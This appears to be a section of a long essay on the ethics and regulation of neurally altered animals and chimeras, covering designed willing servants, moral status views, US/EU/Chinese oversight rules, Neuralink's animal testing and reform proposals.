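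A stimulated reward therefore undermines Pepper and Healey's first condition as well as the evidence for assent. An animal has no real opportunity to refuse if the operator can almost guarantee that it prefers to work. Someone who cares only about welfare could still judge the work by other evidence, such as stress hormones, injuries and how the animal behaves off duty. But the animal's eagerness is no longer a defense of the work.

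Handlers can sometimes get the evidence back by switching off the implant, leaving the loft door open and putting food both inside and outside, then seeing whether the pigeon still goes to the launch site. They would have to repeat this for a good while, because a bird that associates the site with reward might keep going there out of habit. A direct command to turn calls for a similar check, because the turn itself shows nothing about the bird's wishes. If the bird hides from its handler before the flight, the handler should treat that as a refusal.

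### Designed to want the work

A maker could avoid implants by designing an animal that wanted its work from the start. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large cow-like animal, bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so, comes to the table and invites the diners to eat it. Arthur, a diner from Earth, calls eating it heartless, and his companion Zaphod replies that it's better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

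The philosopher Steve Petersen defends a milder version. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, is mostly interested in robots, but he means his argument to cover artificial persons made of flesh too. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has desires they didn't choose, such as the desire for food.
2. A desire from a designer is no less one's own than a desire from evolution.
3. So a person designed to love folding laundry folds it as freely as other people paint or do mathematics.
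4. Those who get clean laundry are not using this person merely as a means, because the person is pursuing ends of their own.
5. Without that desire, this person would not have existed, so the design has made nobody worse off.
6. So it can be permissible to make such a person.

Petersen supports the second premise by imagining that natural selection one day produces humans who love helping others, and that a machine then builds an exact duplicate of one of them. It would be odd to say that the original is free and the duplicate is not. He also mentions Labradors, which people bred to enjoy fetching, though the dogs themselves clearly want the ball.

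Petersen thinks it would be wrong to design someone to lead a miserable life or to crave dangerous tasks. He also thinks it would be wrong to force a laundry lover to continue if they thought it over and lost the desire. If the laundry ran out, in his view, people would owe them more, even if that meant dirtying clothes unnecessarily. He thinks creating Adams's animal is probably impermissible, and admits that even his milder cases sometimes feel "ethically fishy" to him.

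Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that where a desire came from matters. He writes about artificial minds, but borrows a human example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hardworking graduate student, and a dean hypnotizes Beth, who is not, so that she works just like Ann. Most people think that only Ann then runs her own life. Bales argues that a maker who gives a being no desires except to serve the maker treats its mind as a tool, even if the being never had any other desires. He also denies that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may leave her no worse off and still wrong her.

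The restaurant example answers Petersen's fifth premise well. Beth's case answers his second less well, because the dean overrode desires she already had, and Petersen suspects that people confuse designing a person with brainwashing one. Chomanski avoids this dispute in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) by objecting to the makers' attitude. He argues that the makers show the vice of manipulativeness even if the servants they make are autonomous.

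The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object on grounds of self-respect. According to Bales, they mainly consider artificial minds that would willingly give up their existence for a trivial human desire. Such a mind fails to recognize that it matters as much as the people it serves. Adams's animal fits this description well, since it can explain itself to strangers and is prepared to die for their dinner. The objection is weaker against a laundry lover who also has friends and other interests, because many people devote their working lives to others without losing self-respect. Bales directs his own argument at "mere servants", which want nothing except to serve.

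Most of this argument is about persons. A dog can't lack self-respect in the relevant sense, because it has no view of its own worth that could be too low. Bales explicitly exempts Labradors, which have plenty of desires of their own and often want to fetch more than anyone wants them to. The considerations divide as follows:

| Consideration | Sentient non-person | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The work should not cause suffering | Applies | Applies |
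| Eagerness should be a response to the work, not to an implant or hunger | Applies | Applies |
| The worker should be able to stop | Applies to the task at hand | Applies to the task and the whole career |
| The worker should be able to question the desire to serve | Does not apply | Applies |
| The worker should recognize its own worth | Does not apply | Applies |
| The worker should consent | Does not apply | Applies |

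Suppose someone bred an ordinary cow to trot eagerly into the slaughterhouse. She would differ from Adams's animal in more than her lack of speech, because she would want to go through a door, not knowing that she would die behind it. She would understand too little to assent to her death, and her eagerness would not reduce the life she would lose. It would spare her fear, which is a real benefit. That is a reason to make slaughter less frightening, but it gives no further reason to kill her.

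Petersen's defense also doesn't cover animals that undergo surgery as adults. A pigeon had wants of its own before Neiry's surgery, so its position is closer to Beth's than to the laundry lover's. Even if it is permissible to create willing servants, it may not be permissible to turn an existing animal into one.

### Fukuyama's servant class

According to Reason, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears a future in which people breed chimpanzees as clever as a ten-year-old child and keep them as slaves. Dvorsky, who advocates uplifting animals, admits that engineers could in theory design them for manual labor, dangerous jobs or sex work, without the mental faculties that would let them notice what was happening to them. He calls this "a repugnant possibility and an affront to humanitarian values". He replies, in effect, that uplift should give animals the standing of persons, and that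 making happy slaves would betray its purpose.

Bailey agrees that people would have to treat successfully uplifted animals as persons. He gives two reasons against making them happy slaves. The first is that he would not want to be one, so he assumes that nobody else would. This is weak, because the animal would be designed to want something Bailey doesn't. The second is that a society dependent on happy slaves would become morally corrupt. That may be true, but it's mainly a worry about the masters.

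A better reason is that Fukuyama's chimpanzee would have the mind of a child. People do not let ten-year-olds take factory jobs, however keen they are, because children do not understand what they are giving up and adults can easily shape what they want. Both concerns would apply to the chimpanzee, and the second would apply more strongly if the people who wanted its labor had also designed its desires.

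Dvorsky's reply condemns the abuse without explaining what would prevent it. Buyers would want an animal clever enough to be useful but not one that could demand wages. If full moral status begins at a threshold, the most profitable animal falls just short of it, and a company would have a reason to improve everything except self-awareness. A graded view of moral status would reduce this incentive, because each improvement would add to what the company owed the animal. A rule that employers must respect an animal's refusal, whether or not the animal is a person, would also reduce it.

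### What the five cases are owed

The table below uses three views. On the sentience view, which follows Singer, similar interests count equally. On the threshold view, which follows Arnason, only persons have rights to life and freedom, but other sentient beings have a right not to suffer wrongful harm. On the species-based view, which follows Cohen, only members of a rational kind have rights, though people still have some duties to animals.

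Other views that give animals standing are stricter than Singer's. Xu and colleagues contrast him with the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that any animal with desires, beliefs and a concern for its own life has rights that no benefit to others can override. On Regan's view, painless killing for research would be wrong in all four cases that involve a whole animal, if the animal meets his description. Pepper and Healey are similarly strict about laboratories. They think an animal's assent is generally irrelevant there, because keeping it as a test subject already fails to respect it.

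The entries assume, as present evidence suggests, that none of the animals is a person. On all three views, whoever altered an animal is responsible for the harm the alteration causes.

| Case | Issue | Sentience view | Threshold view | Species-based view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered pigeon | Pain | Counts fully, including pain from the surgery | No wrongful harm | No needless cruelty |
| | Confinement | Room to fly, and company if it misses other birds | Better housing only if it suffers | Decent housing |
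| | Killing | Weigh the good life it would lose | No wrong if painless | Permissible for a good purpose |
| | Refusal | Usually let it stay home, and check with the implant off | Check for distress | No claim, but check for cruelty |
| Rat guided by a computer | Pain | Counts fully, including any thirst used in training | No wrongful harm | No needless cruelty |
| | Confinement | Company and places to explore | Better housing only if it suffers | Decent housing |
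| | Killing | Weigh the good life it would lose | No wrong if painless | Permissible for useful research |
| | Refusal | Usually let it stop in the maze | Check for distress | No claim, but check for cruelty |
| Monkey with a human gene | Pain | Counts fully, along with any dread beforehand | No wrongful harm | No needless cruelty |
| | Confinement | Much more than a bare cage, since it can miss more | Better housing if it suffers, freedom if it became a person | Good housing, however clever it is |
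| | Killing | Weigh the good life it would lose and any wants about its future | No wrong if painless, unless it became a person | Permissible for important research |
| | Refusal | Usually stop, except for care it needs | Check for distress, and obey if it became a person | No claim, but check for cruelty |
| Mouse with human brain tissue | Pain | Counts fully for the mouse, and for the graft if it can feel | No wrongful harm to the mouse, or to a graft that can feel | No needless cruelty |
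| | Confinement | Housing that allows for its anxiety | Better housing only if it suffers | Decent housing |
| | Killing | Weigh the good life it would lose | No wrong if painless | Permissible if ancestry makes it a mouse, doubtful if its brain decides its kind |
| | Refusal | Usually stop the test | Check for distress | No claim if it is a mouse |
| Neurons on a chip | All four | Nothing, unless they can feel | Nothing, unless they can feel | Nothing to the cells, but respect for the human donor's wishes |

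## Who oversees these animals and hybrids, and what do the rules miss?

On all three views in the table above, people owe the pigeon, the rat, the monkey and the mouse at least some protection from harm. Their legal protection depends mostly on their species, who pays for the work and whether it counts as research, and much less on what the individual animal can feel or think.

### How a committee reviews a brain implant

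Suppose an American company wants to put electrodes into the brains of ten rhesus monkeys to find out whether stimulation improves their memory. The main federal law is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces. The company has to register with the USDA and appoint an animal care committee of at least three people, including a veterinarian and somebody with no other connection to the company. The review then runs roughly like this:

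1. The researchers explain in writing why they need animals, why monkeys, and why ten of them. They also have to look for alternatives to any painful procedure. These requirements reflect a 1959 book by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch, who proposed that scientists should replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause less suffering.
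2. The committee checks the plans for anesthesia and pain relief. Each year the company reports its animals to the USDA in categories: B for animals it keeps but has not yet used, C for those that felt little or no pain, D for those whose pain it relieved with drugs, and E for those whose pain it left untreated because drugs would have spoiled the results. Monkeys that have brain surgery under anesthesia normally count as D.
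3. The researchers set humane endpoints, which are conditions for ending the experiment early to spare the animal, often by killing it. An example is an infection around the implant that antibiotics cannot clear.
4. The committee approves the plan, requires changes or rejects it. Its members inspect the laboratory every six months, and USDA inspectors must visit at least once a year.

Replacement, reduction and refinement can help these monkeys somewhat. The committee might find that rats could be used instead, that six monkeys would be enough if each served as its own comparison, or that the monkeys would work as well for fruit as for water when thirsty. But the committee can make these changes without questioning the experiment's goal. The Act bars the USDA from interfering in the design of research, and it does not require a committee to decide whether a slightly better memory in monkeys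 is worth ten brain operations.

The review also has no step for what happens if the experiment works. A monkey whose memory improved might need different care, and on a graded view of moral status people would owe it more, but its pain category would be D whether or not the implant worked.

### The United States, Europe and China

The United States has a second set of rules for research that receives public health funding, mainly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The European Union has one main law, Directive 2010/63.

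| | US Animal Welfare Act | US public funding rules | EU Directive 2010/63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | Warm-blooded animals, except mice, rats and birds bred for research, and farm animals in farm research | All live vertebrates | Live vertebrates, and cephalopods such as octopuses |
| Who approves a project | The institution's own committee | The institution's own committee, with at least five members | A national authority, which weighs harm against benefit |
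| Rating of suffering | Categories B to E, reported each year | No separate scale | Non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe, assigned in advance |
| Limit on suffering | Untreated pain is allowed if the results depend on it | Much the same | No severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can ease, except in rare cases |
| Inspection | Every laboratory yearly | Mostly self-reporting | A third of laboratories yearly, and every laboratory that uses primates |

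In the United States, the protection of a mouse with human brain tissue depends on who makes it. Congress excluded mice, rats and birds bred for research from the Animal Welfare Act in 2002. Stanford takes public money, so its animal care committee reviews work on mice, and the committee approved the xenocortical mice. A company that funded the same experiment itself would need no federal approval on animal welfare grounds. It would have to report any hamsters it used, but not the mice. The veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated in 2021 that American laboratories use about 111 million mice and rats a year. Others think the number is far lower, but few doubt that the exclusion covers most laboratory mammals.

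The European system is stricter, at least on paper. Creating a genetically altered animal that may suffer counts as a procedure in itself, so an experiment like the one in Kunming would need approval before any monkey was born. After any project on primates, the authority also has to check whether the harms and benefits turned out as expected. But although the authority rates suffering, it doesn't have to consider whether an animal's abilities have changed.

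Chinese institutions need a license to breed or use laboratory animals. A voluntary 2018 national standard describes how their committees should review animal welfare. Since December 2023, outside experts have also had to do a second review of some projects, including research that puts human stem cells into an animal embryo and lets the animal develop in the womb. The list of these projects does not specifically mention adding a human gene to a monkey.

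### Great apes

Lawmakers have come closest to protecting animals because of their minds in their rules on great apes. An EU directive allows experiments on great apes only in exceptional cases, to save the species or to deal with a serious human disease, and its preamble justifies this by citing the apes' "most advanced social and behavioural skills". No US law bans such research, but the NIH stopped supporting invasive experiments on chimpanzees in 2015. That year the government also listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so anyone who wants to harm one needs a permit.

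Even so, the European ban applies by species, so a monkey with an ape's abilities would get only the protection of a monkey.

American policy is moving against all primate research. According to The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has closed its primate program, and the NIH has approached one of its national primate centers about becoming a sanctuary. These changes would protect enhanced monkeys in those laboratories along with ordinary ones, but would not cover monkeys that a private company paid for itself.

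### Neuralink

The best-known test of the American system is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016 to build brain implants for people. It has tried its implants on monkeys, pigs, sheep and rats. From 2017 to 2020 it paid $1.4 million to use facilities at the University of California, Davis, according to *Neuralink's Cruel Brain Experiments*, published by the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. The committee campaigns against animal experiments and is Neuralink's most persistent critic.

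The public dispute over Neuralink's monkeys began in February 2022, when the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine filed a complaint with the USDA, *Violations of the Animal Welfare Act at University of California, Davis* (2022). The group had obtained records of 23 monkeys with implants and said that staff later had to euthanize 15 of them. Neuralink admitted killing eight, Fortune (2022) reported.

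That December, Reuters reported complaints from Neuralink staff that rushed work was causing needless animal suffering and death. It identified four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, in which human errors weakened the results, so the company repeated the tests and killed more animals. By its count, the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including just over 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Most of the others were presumably mice and rats, which the Animal Welfare Act does not cover. Fortune (2022) reported that the USDA's inspector general had by then opened an investigation at a federal prosecutor's request.

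USDA inspectors visited both of Neuralink's sites in January 2023 and found no animal welfare breaches (Taylor, 2023, *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm*). The department knew of one earlier incident, in 2019, when a surgeon closed holes in a monkey's skull with a sealant that the animal care committee had not approved. Because Neuralink had reported the incident itself, it received no citation under the policy of the time. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine says that this policy, which the USDA dropped in 2021, hid an unknown number of violations at laboratories across the country.

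The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device may go into people, inspected Neuralink in June 2023. According to BusinessLIVE (2024), its inspectors found problems with record-keeping and quality control in California but none in Texas. Reuters' *US FDA cited animal lab at Musk’s Neuralink for ‘objectionable conditions’* (2024) reports that the agency later told Congress it had found "objectionable conditions or practices" but thought voluntary fixes were enough.

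The inspector general's investigation might have gone further, but in January 2025 the Trump administration fired the inspector general, Phyllis Fong. The Daily Beast reported that her office was still investigating Neuralink at the time, and the office does not appear to have published any findings. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the company announced FDA approval for its first pivotal trial, the kind of study that could support a request to sell the implant. More than 30 people had by then taken part in its studies. The company has not stopped using animals, since Rise for Animals' *Neuralink [Del Valle, TX]*, published by an activist group, lists a USDA inspection report and an annual report for the Texas site for 2025.

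Officials have confirmed one breach and some poor record-keeping. This is fairly good evidence that Neuralink mostly complied with the rules in the period the inspectors looked at, but it has little bearing on the staff's complaint. A botched experiment on pigs is not a violation if the committee approves more pigs. The FDA was checking whether it could trust the company's data, which matters for human patients but is a poor guide to what the monkeys went through. However, the accusers are a campaign group and employees whom Reuters did not name, and no official has confirmed their account.

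Members of Congress raised concerns about Neuralink's animal oversight committee after Reuters reported that it was filled with company insiders who might profit from the implant. The agriculture secretary, Thomas Vilsack, replied that the law required a veterinarian and one outsider, and that Neuralink had both. He was right, but the other members can always outvote one outsider. The same people may have to decide whether a more capable animal is still a suitable subject, and they should not make that decision alone.

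### Extra rules for neural chimeras

Scientists who put human cells into an animal's brain face further rules, most of them voluntary. The strictest restrict funding. In 2015 the NIH stopped funding research that puts human stem cells into very early animal embryos, and the ban was still in place when Koplin and Savulescu (2019) surveyed the law in *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*. They point out that a team at the Salk Institute in California made human-pig fetuses anyway, largely with money from private foundations. The ban does not cover human tissue grafted into a newborn mouse.

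The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) are voluntary but influential, because universities, funders and journals use them. The August 2025 update covered only embryo models grown from stem cells (ISSCR, 2025), so the 2021 text on chimeras still stands. Under that text, transplants after birth are generally of little concern, though transplants into the brain need more care. Work that starts with animal embryos needs specialized review.

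The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also published a report in 2021. According to Farahany and Seth, it recommended that oversight depend largely on whether an animal's capacities might change, which is the right question. The report described three tiers of review, but its examples put transplants into the brains of newborn mice in a tier that needs no additional review, and it gave no criteria for moving an experiment to a higher tier.

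The most recent document is *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, published in September 2026. (An assembloid is several organoids joined together.) It came out of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists. They noted that animal care committees assume an animal's basic capacities will stay the same, which is the same gap we saw with the imaginary memory implant. They also noted that nobody knows how much of this research is going on, because no central record exists.

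Pașca co-hosted the meeting, and the xenocortical mouse study's lead author attended. Their involvement may help explain why most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules, but it does not discredit the report, since few other people know the field so well.

Scientists outside the United States face the same uncertainty. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, reviewed 86 articles for a hospital ethics committee in Jiaxing, China, and found no agreed numerical limit on how far human cells may integrate into an animal's brain.

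| Source | Monitoring | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell society, 2021 | Record normal behavior first, run pilot studies, then keep checking the animal's welfare | No finding specified that should pause the work |
| National Academies, 2021 | Develop ways to assess pain and consciousness, and compare altered with unaltered animals | No criteria |
| Asilomar meeting, 2025 | Track the whole field, and compare organoids with animals whose capacities are known | Define triggers for ethical review, and signs of distress that should end an experiment |
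| Guo and Zhang | Require a detailed plan for tracking how far human cells integrate | Require criteria for ending the experiment, set in advance |
| Farahany and Seth | Report on welfare and behavior at fixed intervals | Give review committees the power to change, pause or end a study |

None of these documents specifies a measurement that should end an experiment. Pașca's team chose to stop early, but no rule required that, and another laboratory could let the tissue mature for much longer.

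### The legal mismatch

A few places have criminal laws on chimeras. Louisiana makes it a crime to knowingly create a human-animal hybrid, and its definition includes an engineered nonhuman with a human brain or one that comes "wholly or predominately from human neural tissues". Arizona has a nearly identical law. Both laws exempt human tissue transplanted into an animal after the embryo stage.

Farahany and Seth argue that the xenocortical mice undermine this exemption. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that human cells spread widely when added to an embryo but stay in one place when added later. Pașca's team transplanted the tissue after birth and still produced a cortex that was almost entirely human. In Louisiana, a scientist who produced a mostly human brain by adding cells to a mouse embryo would commit a crime, while one who got much the same result with Pașca's method would not.

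The argument is good, with two reservations. The mice keep all their own tissue below the cortex, so a court might decide that their brains are not predominantly human. Timing also still matters because cells added to an embryo can end up anywhere in the body, including the ovaries or testes, while grafted brain tissue is very unlikely to do so.

Legislators could fix the mismatch by ignoring timing and counting human tissue, but the amount of human tissue is a poor guide to an animal's abilities. Mice with human glial cells outperformed ordinary mice, while xenocortical mice, which have far more human tissue in the cortex, did not.

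Laws elsewhere have a different gap, because they treat the two directions of cell transfer differently. Australia bans putting animal cells into a human embryo, but when Koplin and Savulescu wrote in 2019 it had no specific ban on putting human cells into an animal embryo. Canada's law had the same gap, though its main funding agencies refused to pay for either kind of research. Swiss law covered human cells from embryos but not stem cells made from adult tissue, because legislators wrote it before that technique existed. In all these countries, lawmakers were mainly thinking about human embryos. Japan used to forbid scientists to transfer animal embryos containing human cells to a womb, but dropped that ban in 2019.

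### Four gaps

Nearly all these rules sort animals by species, which is Kagan's practical solution to the problem that nobody can measure every mind. This works for ordinary animals but fails for enhanced ones, because enhancement is meant to make an individual unlike its species. Koplin and Savulescu add that animal research rules generally don't account for degrees of moral status. A committee may demand better reasons for using a monkey than for using a mouse, but it has no standard procedure for demanding better reasons partway through an experiment if the monkey changes.

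**Invertebrates.** Neither set of American rules covers invertebrates, and the EU directive covers only cephalopods among them. Australia's national code covers only vertebrates and cephalopods, so work on the cockroaches that inject drugs would not normally need an ethics committee's approval. In 2022 Britain legally recognized crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, but the main practical result was a committee that reports on government policy. Birch's precautionary rule would give cyborg cockroaches some protection if lawmakers adopted it.

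**Commercial work.** The EU directive applies to science and education, and the Animal Welfare Act applies to research, exhibition, transport and the animal trade. A pigeon that photographs a building site for a paying customer fits none of these categories, although the experiments behind the service would count as research. Cruelty laws apply to such a bird, but they mostly forbid unnecessary suffering, and a court may accept that a profitable use is necessary. Neiry sells its service in Russia, where a 2018 law against cruelty excludes laboratory and farm animals. That law would not protect the dairy cows with implants, and it is unclear whether it would protect a pigeon that belongs to a laboratory but works for customers.

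English law is better suited to the problem. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offense to interfere with an animal's sensitive tissue or bone unless the purpose is medical treatment or an exemption applies. Opening a healthy pigeon's skull to sell photographs would presumably be a crime, though a licensed laboratory could do the same operation for research. The ban covers the surgery but not steering the animal afterward, so it would do less to protect a bird operated on abroad.

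**Neurons on a chip.** Hank Greely, the Stanford law professor who hosted the Asilomar meeting with Pașca, told Lius in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* that review boards protect human research subjects and animal care committees protect animals, but organoids are "neither". The stem cell society requires only that scientists report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue. A company that rents out neurons faces even less oversight if it does not publish or apply for grants.

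At present, the donors have more at stake than the cells. People who gave skin or blood for medical research may not expect neurons grown from their cells to steer a robot dog. John Evans of the University of California, San Diego, surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans in 2021, and 38% believed that a brain organoid could share its donor's thoughts. That belief is almost certainly wrong, but anyone who holds it has an obvious reason to want to be asked. Pașca's donors specifically agreed to have their cells transplanted into animals, and Farahany and Seth want this kind of consent to become normal practice.

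### Proposals for reform

The most detailed proposal comes from Farahany and Seth. They want independent review to become compulsory when an experiment crosses certain thresholds. Some thresholds are visible in the plan:

- letting the human tissue mature for longer than Pașca's team did
- using assembloids instead of single organoids
- starting with animal embryos
- moving to a new species

Review would also follow if an animal acquired abilities beyond those typical of its species, or if the transplant left it worse off than an ordinary animal. Researchers would register their plan before the transplant and publish a standard report at the end, which Farahany and Seth compare to the "system cards" that AI companies publish with new models. Anyone who wanted to use pigs or monkeys would have to show what they could not learn from rodents.

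The threshold for new abilities is the best idea in this list, because it depends on what the individual animal can do and not on its species or the source of its cells. But the proposal covers only chimeras and transplants, so it would not have triggered a review of Hampson's monkeys, enhanced with electrodes, or the Kunming monkeys, enhanced with a gene. Every animal care committee could put the same question on its form, and for most experiments the answer would take one line. Researchers would say whether the work might change what the animal can feel, remember or understand, how they would find out, and what they would do about it.

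Koplin and Savulescu compare five kinds of law, from a complete ban on part-human embryos to no restriction, and prefer the two moderate options. One would allow live chimeras only if human cells made no significant contribution to the brain. The other would allow human cells in the brain but forbid experiments until someone had determined the animal's moral status. The second is more attractive in theory, but it would require scientists to settle a question that philosophers have not settled, using tests that are themselves experiments on an animal of unknown status. Farahany and Seth face the same difficulty, since evidence about a new kind of animal can come only from making one. They propose proceeding in small steps with checkpoints fixed in advance, which seems the most workable response.

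Porsdam Mann, Sun and Hermerén (2019), in *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research*, offer committees a test instead of a law. They start from the principle that no chimera should get worse treatment than its own moral status warrants, whatever its species. An experiment must then meet four conditions:

1. The goal is important.
2. The method will help to achieve it.
3. No less risky or controversial method would do as well.
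4. The means are not excessive for the goal.

Growing tissue in chimeras for cosmetic surgery would fail the first condition. The xenocortical mice clearly meet it as a possible model of disease, but it is less clear that they meet the second, because outside scientists doubt how closely the hybrid brain behaves like a human one. The framework helps expose such weaknesses, but a committee must still decide how important the work has to be to justify a given amount of harm.

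### The case against more rules

Much of the 2025 Asilomar Conference report reads as a warning against excessive oversight. Its working groups thought an oversight system would fail if it were too bureaucratic, too broad or underfunded. Patient advocates said they did not want research to slow down. Participants also thought that capacities nobody has observed did not justify prohibiting research, though they accepted that the lack of evidence does not rule those capacities out and that restrictions might become necessary.

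Savulescu argues that if a disease kills 100,000 people a year, whoever delays the cure by a year is responsible for 100,000 deaths. This is a strong argument against banning a promising line of research. It is much weaker against a review that takes a few weeks, or a rule that researchers must report what they see. Most experiments also do not lead to a cure.

Strict rules can also move research to other funders or countries without stopping it. The Salk team used private money, and Asilomar participants noted that primate research is a national priority in some parts of the world while others are banning it. If the United States banned enhanced monkeys, scientists might make the same monkeys elsewhere, under weaker supervision. This is a reason to have international guidelines that journals enforce, since scientists everywhere want to publish. Such guidelines would have little effect on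 a company like Neiry, which can sell its service without publishing.

The strongest objection is about priorities. Nobody has yet made an animal that is clearly a person, while the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats, which make up most of the mammals in American laboratories. Congress could probably do more for enhanced mice by ending that exclusion than by passing a law on chimeras, and it would also help a vast number of ordinary mice. But this would add considerably to the USDA's work, because it would have many more animals to inspect. According to Henderson (2026), in *USDA Lost 18 Percent of Workforce in First Six Months*, the department lost nearly a fifth of its staff in the first half of 2025.
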